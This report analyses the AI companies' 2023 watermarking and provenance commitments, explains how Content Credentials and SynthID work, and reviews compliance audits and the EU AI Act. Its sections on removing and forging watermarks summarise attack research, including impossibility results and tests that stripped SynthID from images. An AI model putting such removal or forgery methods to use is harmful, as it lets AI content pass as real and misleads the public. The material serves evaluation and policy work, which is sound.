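# Watermarking and content provenance in the AI companies' 2023 voluntary commitments

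## What did the companies promise in 2023?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their products. In the fifth, the provenance commitment, they promised to develop ways for people to tell whether an image, a video or a sound recording came from AI. Nine more companies later signed up to the commitments, which have no legal force.

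The promise responded to worries about political misinformation in the 2024 US presidential election and about fraud. Fake images had circulated for years, but most were crude and cost a lot to make. By May 2023, generative AI tools could clone a voice or make a highly realistic image or video in seconds, at minimal cost, according to the Associated Press's *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters* (2023). Political campaigns had apparently begun to use them. In June, a video from Florida governor Ron DeSantis, then a Republican presidential candidate, included three pictures of his rival Donald Trump hugging the public-health official Anthony Fauci. All three appear to be AI-generated, according to Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023).

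### Watermarks, provenance metadata and detectors

Three terms recur in the rest of this report. Their definitions draw on NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of the field by the US government's standards agency.

- A **watermark** is a signal placed in the content itself: in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording or the word choices of a text. Stock-photo agencies use visible ones. The watermarks at issue here are mostly invisible, and only software can find them. A watermark may show nothing beyond its own presence, or it may hold data such as an ID or a timestamp.
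- **Provenance metadata** is a record that accompanies the content in separate fields of the file. It can list the tool that made an image and the edits that followed. The issuer can sign the record cryptographically, so that anyone can check who issued it.
- A **detector** is a tool that looks for a particular provider's watermark or metadata. Other software tries to guess from the look or style of a piece whether AI made it, which is a different and less certain business.

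A single image can involve metadata, a watermark and a detector. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street and downloads it. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the file carries signed metadata under an open standard called C2PA, and its pixels contain an invisible Google DeepMind watermark called SynthID. A screenshot of the picture loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. Anyone who receives the screenshot can upload it to OpenAI's detector, which checks for both.

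If the detector finds either the metadata or the watermark, the picture almost certainly came from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI warns on its help page that this does not make the picture accurate, unedited or honestly captioned. The person who uploaded the picture learns very little if the detector finds nothing, because someone may have stripped the metadata, editing may have degraded the watermark, or the picture may predate both.

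### The commitment, clause by clause

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the commitments after a short preamble by the administration. OpenAI, one of the signatories, republished the list word for word in *Moving AI governance forward*. The provenance commitment is one paragraph with five important parts.

The companies promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A company could therefore keep this part of the promise with signed metadata alone, which a screenshot doesn't preserve, or with a watermark alone, which may hold much less information. NIST later suggested using the two together, with the watermark likely to survive as an image moves between platforms and the metadata carrying the detail.

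The companies also promised to develop "tools or APIs" to check whether a piece of content came from their own system. (An API is an interface that lets other software use a service.) Because each detector need only cover its own company's content, someone with a suspicious image of unknown origin would have to try them one by one. Even if every result were negative, the image could still have come from a generator made by a company that never signed. OpenAI's checking page, for example, accepts images, audio files and PDFs but looks only for OpenAI's own signals. The companies did not say who should have access to the detectors. On a literal reading, a company could offer its detector only to selected newsrooms or social media platforms.

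Under the commitments, the watermark or metadata "should include an identifier of the service or model" that made the content, but "need not" include anything that identifies the user. A mark can therefore show which company's model made a fake recording without showing who asked for it. Leaving out user information protects ordinary users' privacy, but it also means the mark will not lead an investigator to a fraudster. The wording does not forbid companies from recording the user's identity, so each company can decide whether to do so.

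The companies pledged to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a technical framework for distinguishing user-generated content from AI-generated content. Many files fall between those categories, such as a real photograph from which someone has used AI to remove a bystander. The White House's preamble set the wider aim of making it easy to tell whether content is in its original form or whether AI has altered or generated it, but the commitment itself refers only to generated content.

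The promise exempts content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" and content that a company designs to be easy to recognise as its AI's work, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. This is sensible up to a point, since few people will mistake a cartoon for news footage. But the companies named no one to decide what counts as readily distinguishable, so in practice the company that makes the generator decides. Also, someone who has never used a particular assistant may not recognise its voice in a forwarded clip.

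### What the wording leaves out

The largest omission is text. The commitment refers to "audio or visual content" throughout, and a White House official confirmed this limit on the day of the announcement, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Titans Promise Watermarks to Expose AI Creations*. DW's *White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content* (2023) and a Reuters story carried by The Tribune as *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety* were among the news reports that wrongly said the system would cover text.

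The error may come from the White House fact sheet released with the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, the administration summarised the promise as making sure that "users know when content is AI generated", without mentioning audio or images. A reporter relying on this summary could easily have assumed that the promise covered all AI-generated content.

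The omission of text matters because text was what most people then knew generative AI for. It also means that the commitment affects the signatories very unevenly. As Anthropic described them in July 2026, its Claude models produce text and a spoken version of that text, so a pledge about audio and visual content hardly applies to the company's main product. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an extension of its provenance work to text for users in the EU, to comply with the EU's AI Act.

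The commitment also leaves out most models. Where the July list's commitments mention particular models, a scope note near the top limits them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Within that scope, the provenance commitment covers only publicly available systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed".

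Taken together, these conditions exclude a good deal:

- Every generator already on the market in July 2023, DALL-E 2 included. Whatever tool made the Trump and Fauci pictures was out in June, so the promise did not reach it.
- Any new generator less powerful than the best existing one, even if it is quite good enough to fool people. A cheap voice cloner does not have to be at the frontier to be useful to a fraudster.
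- Any frontier generator that a company releases before it has finished its watermark.

The last of these gives companies an incentive to delay. The commitment has no deadline, so the longer a company takes to develop its watermark, the fewer of its models the promise covers. The list of examples also includes no voice or video system, and it is unclear what it would mean for a voice model to be "overall more powerful" than GPT-4.

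The companies also left the word "robust" undefined, though a definition would not have been hard to sketch. Engineers already describe detectors by the share of marked files they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms, and a commitment could have set a figure for that share after common changes such as cropping or compression. The technology was immature, which is a fair reason for leaving out a number in July 2023. The same White House official conceded that there was "technical work to be done", and as late as November 2024 NIST cautioned that researchers had not fully examined how well many of these techniques work. But this hardly explains why the companies set no date for agreeing on a number.

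The commitments also did not establish who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted on the day of the announcement in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. O'Brien and Miller quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said history suggested that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

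Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, ran into the practical consequences when they tried to score the signatories. They found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, and no mechanism for monitoring progress or informing the public about it. They had to write their own yes-or-no questions, using excerpts from the commitments. For the provenance commitment they arrived at four:

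- Does the company have robust provenance or watermarking for audio?
- Does it have the same for visual content?
- Has it developed a tool or API to check whether content came from its system?
- Does it work with peers and standards bodies on a shared framework?

The word "robust" remains in the first two questions, still without a threshold. Wang and colleagues also point out that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything about what they do, and it covers only the capabilities and limits of their models. Companies therefore don't have to disclose whether they are keeping the provenance commitment.

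### Who signed, and when

The companies joined in three rounds:

- **21 July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **12 September 2023:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, as listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
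- **26 July 2024:** Apple, which the administration announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The companies that joined in September signed a slightly different list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Its provenance commitment matches the July one word for word, but the scope note changed so that the commitments applied to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced.

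The difference between the July and September wordings is small for a company already at the frontier but considerable for one some way behind. Under the July wording, the promise would not have covered any generator such a company released unless it overtook the industry's best. The September wording covers the company's next flagship model. Neither wording covers existing products or new models weaker than the company's own best.

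The administration did not explain in either of its September documents whether the new scope also bound the first seven companies, and it did not mention scope in its announcement about Apple. So it is unclear which version applies to those eight companies, half of the sixteen signatories.

The September list also notes that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, but it does not specify which company has which responsibilities. A promise to mark images and audio matters a great deal for Adobe or Stability AI, which make image generators. It is less clear what Scale AI, whose main business is preparing training data, would have to do. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of the commitments generally and recommend that future ones target specific companies or specific layers of the supply chain.

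### The "Trust" heading and the expiry clause

The eight commitments come under three headings. "Safety" covers adversarial testing of models and sharing information about risks. "Security" covers protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The provenance commitment is the first item under the third heading, "Trust", which also covers public reporting, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. In the preamble, the White House described trust as a duty to "do right by the public" and placed biological and cyber risks under safety. The list the companies signed thus treats marking AI content as part of AI governance but separates it from testing for dangerous capabilities.

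The second detail is how long the promise lasts. The companies said they intended the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This fits how the administration described the commitments. In July it called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September a bridge to government action. But the clause does not specify which country's regulations would count or how close a match "substantially" requires, so it is debatable whether a European or US state law could end the companies' promise to an American president.

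President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, did not end the commitments. President Biden had signed the order in October 2023, building on the commitments and giving federal agencies a long list of tasks. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked it, lists dozens of Biden-era actions but not the companies' commitments. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the rescission did not undo the commitments. They were the companies' own promises, and their text ties their end to new regulation rather than to a change of president.

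## How do Content Credentials and SynthID work, and how easily are they defeated?

The commitment let the companies choose the technique. The two main ones are Content Credentials, which are signed metadata under the C2PA standard, and SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. Both reliably identify unaltered files. But ordinary sharing often destroys Content Credentials, and in a small 2026 test, eight methods removed SynthID's image watermark from every picture tested.

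### How a file gets its Content Credentials

The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members. Take the earlier example of an AI picture of a flooded street. As C2PA (2025) describes the process, it goes roughly like this:

1. The image generator writes statements about the file, called assertions. They must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and can say that an AI model made the picture.
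2. The generator computes a hash of the file and adds it to the statements. A hash is a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes, so it ties the statements to this exact file.
3. The generator signs the bundle with a private key. A certificate links that key to the signer, for example OpenAI or a camera maker.
4. Later, the reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list.

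Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a site is what it claims to be.

If someone then edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". The new file usually doesn't contain the original picture, so readers can't recheck the original's hash. They have to trust that the editing program checked it at the time, as C2PA explains in its guide to the standard.

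If a file passes every check, the reader knows who signed its statements and that neither the statements nor the picture has changed since, but the statements may still be false. C2PA acknowledges this, and its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity.

### Lost and false credentials

Content Credentials most often fail without an attacker. Resizing or re-saving a picture in software that doesn't support the standard can remove the credentials, as a screenshot can, or leave them attached to a file that no longer matches the hash. C2PA acknowledges that this happens routinely on social media platforms, which make smaller copies of pictures for display.

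C2PA's optional remedy is to keep a copy of the signed record in an online repository and put a watermark containing an ID in the picture. Software can then use the ID to fetch the record. If there is no watermark, the software can search for a picture that looks the same, but C2PA recommends that a person review these matches because they are approximate.

A valid signature on a false record is rarer but more damaging. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days Adam Horshack, a photography forum user, showed that a flaw in the multiple-exposure function could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that he did not have to break the cryptography. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*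 (2025) reported that he then obtained a valid signature for an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to the customer email in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. That included the certificates of customers who had signed only genuine photographs.

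Revocation works only if the reader's software checks for it. Heise online's *Photo news* reported that some checking sites kept accepting the false pictures. The C2PA standard recommends, but does not require, that files include information on whether a certificate is still valid.

### SynthID for images

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the SynthID system for images, which Google had by then used on more than ten billion images and video frames. The system uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a marked version that looks the same to a person. The decoder takes any picture and gives a score for whether the mark is there.

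Google DeepMind trains the two networks together. The encoder marks a picture, software distorts the marked and unmarked versions at random (by cropping or compressing them, for instance), and the decoder tries to tell which is which. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, within a limit on how different the marked picture may look. In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

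minimise E[ loss(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + loss(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, τ a random distortion, d the visible difference between two pictures and ε the limit on that difference. The correct answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. A looser limit allows a sturdier mark that can hold more data, but reduces picture quality.

SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, so it can mark the output of any generator, including another company's. The version that Google DeepMind offers to partners can also store 136 bits of data in the mark, enough to record which customer or model a picture came from.

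Gowal and colleagues tested this version on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits. They set the threshold so that about one unmarked picture in 1,000 would cause a false alarm. The detector found 99.98% of marked pictures after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the harshest ones. The best rival system found 90.6% and 83.4%. These figures come from the developer, which also chose the edits, but they suggest that everyday handling rarely destroys the mark.

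At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a platform that screened a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them. An operator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, which misses more marked pictures, or by letting the detector return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. Gowal and colleagues describe a way to do the latter.

### SynthID for text

In text, the signal has to go into the choice of words. Language models write one token at a time (a word or part of a word). The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, replaced this simple draw with a knockout tournament:

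1. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to give every candidate token a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Without the key, the scores look like coin flips.
2. It draws several candidates using the model's probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round goes through. A random choice settles ties.
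4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute the scores and averages them. Marked text should score higher than chance. The detector doesn't need access to the language model.

In a simplified version with whole words and a single round, suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a 50% chance each, and the software draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and the winner's average score is 0.5. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the winner scores 0 only if both words score 0. That happens one time in four, so the average is 0.75. The overall average is 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text.

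One word tells the detector almost nothing, but the evidence builds up. In unmarked text of n words, chance moves the average away from 0.5 by a typical amount (the standard deviation) of 0.5/√n. If every word were a choice like this one, the results would be:

| Text | Expected average score | Standard deviation from chance | Distance above 0.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 0.625 | 0.025 | 5 |
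| 25 words | 0.625 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 400 words, with the signal lost at half the positions | 0.5625 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

Unmarked text would reach five standard deviations by chance about once in three million tries, but it would reach 1.25 about once in ten. A teacher who flagged essays at 2.5 standard deviations would wrongly flag around six of every 1,000 honest ones.

Editing causes the kind of loss shown in the last row. Each token's score also depends on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. Light editing therefore weakens the watermark, and a complete rewrite removes it.

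The watermark also leaves no signal where only one word is right. After "2 + 2 =", the software would draw "4" both times, and the average would stay at 0.5. The method therefore works poorly on short factual answers and on much computer code. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, when they used language models to rewrite existing material with a watermark. Most methods worked well on books but struggled on code, which has to keep working after the rewrite.

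Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments, so each token gave more evidence than in the example, though later rounds added less and less. Unlike separate coin flips, the scores in real text aren't all independent, because a repeated phrase produces the same scores each time. This can make human text look marked. To correct for it, Fernandez and colleagues counted repeated phrases only once and tested 50 keys on unmarked text to find one that gave accurate false-alarm rates.

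The watermark seems to have little effect on quality. In the example, "big" and "large" would each still appear half the time on average across different keys. Google compared watermarked and unmarked answers in a live test of about 20 million Gemini responses, and the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

Claude's text watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic uses its own key, so its detector cannot recognise text from Gemini, and Google's detector cannot recognise text from Claude. A positive result means that Claude probably chose many of the words, but not necessarily that it wrote the piece. If a person writes an essay in French and Claude translates it into English, the translation has the mark.

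Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that the detector could flag text that Claude had only proofread. But Anthropic's explanation suggests that this would be unusual, since a few corrected words may contain too little of the watermark to detect.

Mixing watermarked text with human text also dilutes the signal, because the detector averages over the whole document. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival watermark from Meta whose detector looks for marked passages within a longer document. It still found them at tenfold dilution, a level at which detectors that averaged over the whole document failed.

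### Removing a watermark

There is a theoretical argument that no watermark can stop a determined attacker. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the content significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good a response to the original request.
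- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality. Enough of these changes, one after another, must be able to lead to a wide range of other good responses.

A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of all possible good responses as watermarked. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a watermarked response, and rejects any that lower its quality, will eventually reach a version the detector doesn't flag. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even to know which watermark is in use.

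The attacker also doesn't have to keep the original meaning. A student who wants to cheat can use a different essay, as long as it has no watermark and would get the same grade. The second assumption fails when a request has only one good answer, but such a request leaves no room for a watermark anyway.

I find the first assumption hard to dispute for text, since a model that can write a good essay can usually recognise one. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. But their proof does not show that removal is always convenient or takes little computation, and they accept that weaker watermarks can still be useful.

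In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SynthID as a deployed system. They generated 20 images with Google's Imagen 3, applied nine removal methods and asked Gemini whether each result still had a SynthID watermark. Eight methods removed the watermark from all 20 images. The ninth, which removed it from none, belongs to a weaker family of attacks that Gowal and colleagues had tested SynthID against.

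The successful methods varied a lot in how much they damaged the pictures. On a combined quality score where higher is better, they ranged from 1.21 to 3.87, while the method that failed to remove the watermark scored 4.07. The least damaging successful method therefore did little more measurable damage than the failed one. However, Gowal and colleagues found that computed scores like these can fail to reflect flaws that are obvious to people.

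Twenty images is a small sample, and even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate of about 86%. Cao and colleagues also relied on Gemini's answers because they had no direct access to the detector. Still, a much larger test would need very different results to show that SynthID resists skilled attackers.

Google DeepMind's stated goal was to make attacks by outsiders "computationally infeasible at scale". But one of the successful methods took only about half a second per image on a single data-centre chip, so the goal seems not to have been met, at least against attackers with the necessary skills.

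New uses of AI can destroy a watermark even when no one is trying to remove it. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that detection of one research watermark fell to 36.3% after AI software turned still images into video.

### Forging a watermark

Removing an AI watermark lets an AI picture pass as an ordinary one. Someone could also forge the watermark on a genuine photograph of, say, police violence and then dismiss the photograph as AI-generated. The Nikon flaw could instead make a fake picture pass as real, because a camera's signature is supposed to indicate a real photograph.

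*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents a method for copying a watermark from a single marked image onto unrelated pictures, without access to the detector. The method is meant for watermarks that software adds to finished pictures, as SynthID does.

This attack may not work on SynthID itself, because Google DeepMind trains SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture it sits in, which should make copying harder. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that the company could store a compact description of every image it generates, and identify a picture as its own only if it has the watermark and matches a stored description. A real photograph with a forged mark would fail this second check, but the company would have to store and search a very large database.

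*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) derives a limit on how faithful a forgery can be when the attacker has no inside access and the watermark is added while the model generates the image. The limit does not apply to SynthID's image watermark, which is of a different type.

### The case for using both

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both accept that their tools are imperfect and, like NIST, favour using metadata and watermarks together. This makes sense as protection against accidental damage, because the things that destroy metadata mostly leave the watermark intact. It is much weaker against deliberate deception, since someone can take a screenshot to remove the metadata and then attack the watermark.

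The two layers can also contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, added a watermark to 500 AI images and then signed credentials that described them only as edited in a photo program. The C2PA standard allows this because it does not require signers to disclose the use of AI. Each image passed both checks separately, even though its credentials left out the AI origin that its watermark showed.

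A check that compared the two layers classified all 3,500 test images correctly. Adding such a check would take little effort, and it seems odd not to. The test made the deception look a little easier than it is, because the researchers signed with a certificate they had made themselves, which software that consults the trust list would have flagged. An approved editing program's certificate would not be flagged this way, and the program may be unable to determine where a picture came from.

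Critics and defenders of watermarks often disagree because they are thinking of different users. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with a determined attacker, such as a propagandist with technical staff. Defenders are mostly thinking of the far larger number of people who post AI-made pictures without trying to hide their origin, and of those who later share the pictures without knowing it. A removable mark still works for both groups. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weak watermarks can help keep AI content out of training data and make misinformation more expensive to produce.

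Both sides are right about the people they describe. How much watermarks reduce deception depends on how many deceivers bother to remove them, which laboratory tests cannot measure. That number could rise quickly if someone builds a removal method into an easy-to-use app.

For now, a missing mark doesn't show whether media is AI-generated. Open models add to the problem because anyone can run them on their own computer, where watermarking is difficult to enforce. In its guide, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials.

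Suppose a newsroom receives 100 suspicious pictures, 50 of them AI-generated, and its detector finds a mark in 30 of those 50. Of the 70 pictures with no detected mark, 20 are AI-generated. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to 29%, which is not enough to publish it as genuine. The 20 undetected AI pictures are also likely to include most of those from people who set out to deceive.

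## Have the companies kept the promise?

Judging by what they have published, the companies have kept the provenance commitment better than the other seven. By the end of 2024, nearly all the signatories that make image or audio generators had published evidence that they mark their output. But in tests, social media platforms often removed the marks or failed to label the marked content. OpenAI and Google did not open their watermark detectors to everyone until 2026, when EU and Californian law began to require such tools.

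### The scorecard

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, including the four on provenance. They used only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score for the provenance commitment was 92.2%, the highest of the eight. Fourteen companies got full marks and Apple got zero. Given that average, the remaining company, Stability AI, must have passed three of the four questions.

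However, eight of the fourteen perfect scores went to companies that make no audio or visual models and so had nothing to mark. Anthropic, for example, got a perfect score more than a year and a half before it began marking Claude's output. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The commitment to protect model weights scored lowest. Wang and colleagues give two averages for it, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and the lower one must be right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

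Part of the gap between the two commitments probably comes from what companies like to publicise. A company has good reason to announce a new watermark, but describing its defences against theft in detail could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may keep commitments without publishing evidence that they do.

A company can also earn a "yes" for something that helps few people. The third provenance question is whether a company has developed a tool to check for its own content, not whether outsiders can use it. Google and OpenAI both got full marks. Yet in October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* reported that OpenAI kept its detector for Sora, its video generator, for internal use and that the public could not use Google's SynthID detector either.

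### Do generators mark their images?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and another that was an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and known watermarks, and read each provider's documentation and any public code.

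Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Nine put a visible mark on the picture, but five of those let at least paying users remove it. The other four are presumably the 8% that the paper's abstract describes as having adequate deepfake labels.

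The industry did poorly overall, but the five products in the sample run by companies that had signed the commitments all marked their images. These were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Most of the unmarked pictures came from smaller apps, many of which run on other companies' models.

Models that anyone can download are a weak point in the commitment. Stability AI releases such models, and Rijsbosch and colleagues often found no watermark on images that other providers generated with them. A signatory can therefore mark everything its own website produces while other providers use its models to generate unmarked images.

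Similarly, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's version of Sora for outside developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

### Do the marks reach anyone?

For most people, a mark is useful only if the app where they see the image or video shows them a notice about it. The Washington Post tested whether apps do this by posting one Sora video, with its Content Credentials intact, to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any warning, and users had to open the video's description to find it.

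One video can't establish a failure rate, but Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

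Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained many of the remaining failures. Meta's generator marked pictures as AI-made with an IPTC metadata tag, while Google and OpenAI put the same information inside Content Credentials. Instagram apparently read the tag but not the credentials, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the version of the C2PA standard that Google used.

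The companies were marking their images but had not agreed on how. The scorecard looks most generous on the part of the commitment about working with peers on a shared framework. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all got full marks for that part, and all three sit on C2PA's steering committee.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That seems too harsh. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video in the test, so the system can work when the generator and the platform use the same format. The companies also promised marks and tools to check them, not labels on social media posts, so a company can deliver what it promised without any user seeing a label.

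### The record of each company

**OpenAI** began adding Content Credentials to DALL-E 3 images in 2024 and later extended them to Sora. In May 2026 it added SynthID to its images and opened a preview of its public checking page. In July it did the same for audio and gave developers an API for running checks from their own software.

Watermarking text took longer. OpenAI had reportedly built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. On 5 October 2026 it announced one called textGrain, which it planned to add to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who use its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

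OpenAI's own tests suggest why it has been cautious. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. OpenAI set it to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

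**Google** has published a far larger figure for marked content than any other signatory here. It says that more than 180 billion images, videos and other items now have SynthID watermarks (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The figure measures how much Google and its partners generate and doesn't show how often anyone checks for the watermarks.

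Google opened its detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Before that, only selected testers could use the site, though people could check for SynthID by asking Gemini.

According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the site recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. This goes beyond the promise, which covered only the detection of each company's own content. But Google does not allow bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so a newsroom with thousands of files to check would need another method.

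**Anthropic** had little to mark under the 2023 promise. Since August 2026 its new Claude models have watermarked their text, and Claude attaches Content Credentials to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. The company is applying both worldwide. Anyone can check a file's credentials with a free tool. The text detector is open only to some organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

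**Meta** says it adds an invisible watermark to its images, but Rijsbosch and colleagues noted that the company had not released a way to detect the watermark. In March 2026 Indicator found no Content Credentials on pictures and videos from Meta's AI website. Instagram also came last in the labelling test, so Meta has the weakest record in practice of the large signatories.

**Microsoft** does better. Its Bing Image Creator attached Content Credentials in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, and its subsidiary LinkedIn tied for first in Indicator's second audit.

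**Amazon and Inflection** got full marks from Wang and colleagues, but none of these field tests included an image generator run by either company, so there is little evidence to compare with those scores. Inflection's perfect score is also not typical of its overall record, since it met only 36.7% of the criteria across all eight commitments.

### What the law now requires

Much of what the companies promised in 2023 is now a legal duty in the EU. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. A large company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is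 higher (Jarovsky, 2026).

Compared with the promise, the law

- covers text,
- applies to systems of any capability, including open-source ones,
- applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there, and
- reaches systems that were already on the market.

The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially change the user's input. It also requires marking only as far as is "technically feasible", and companies can dispute what that means, much as they could with "robust" in 2023. But a regulator can now check a company's claim about what is feasible.

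The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, which Ball (2026) identifies in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the EU market until 2 December. Ball also points out that even when a provider complies fully, a person who receives the picture in a group chat will learn nothing from its machine-readable mark. A separate part of Article 50 requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, which covers some of these cases.

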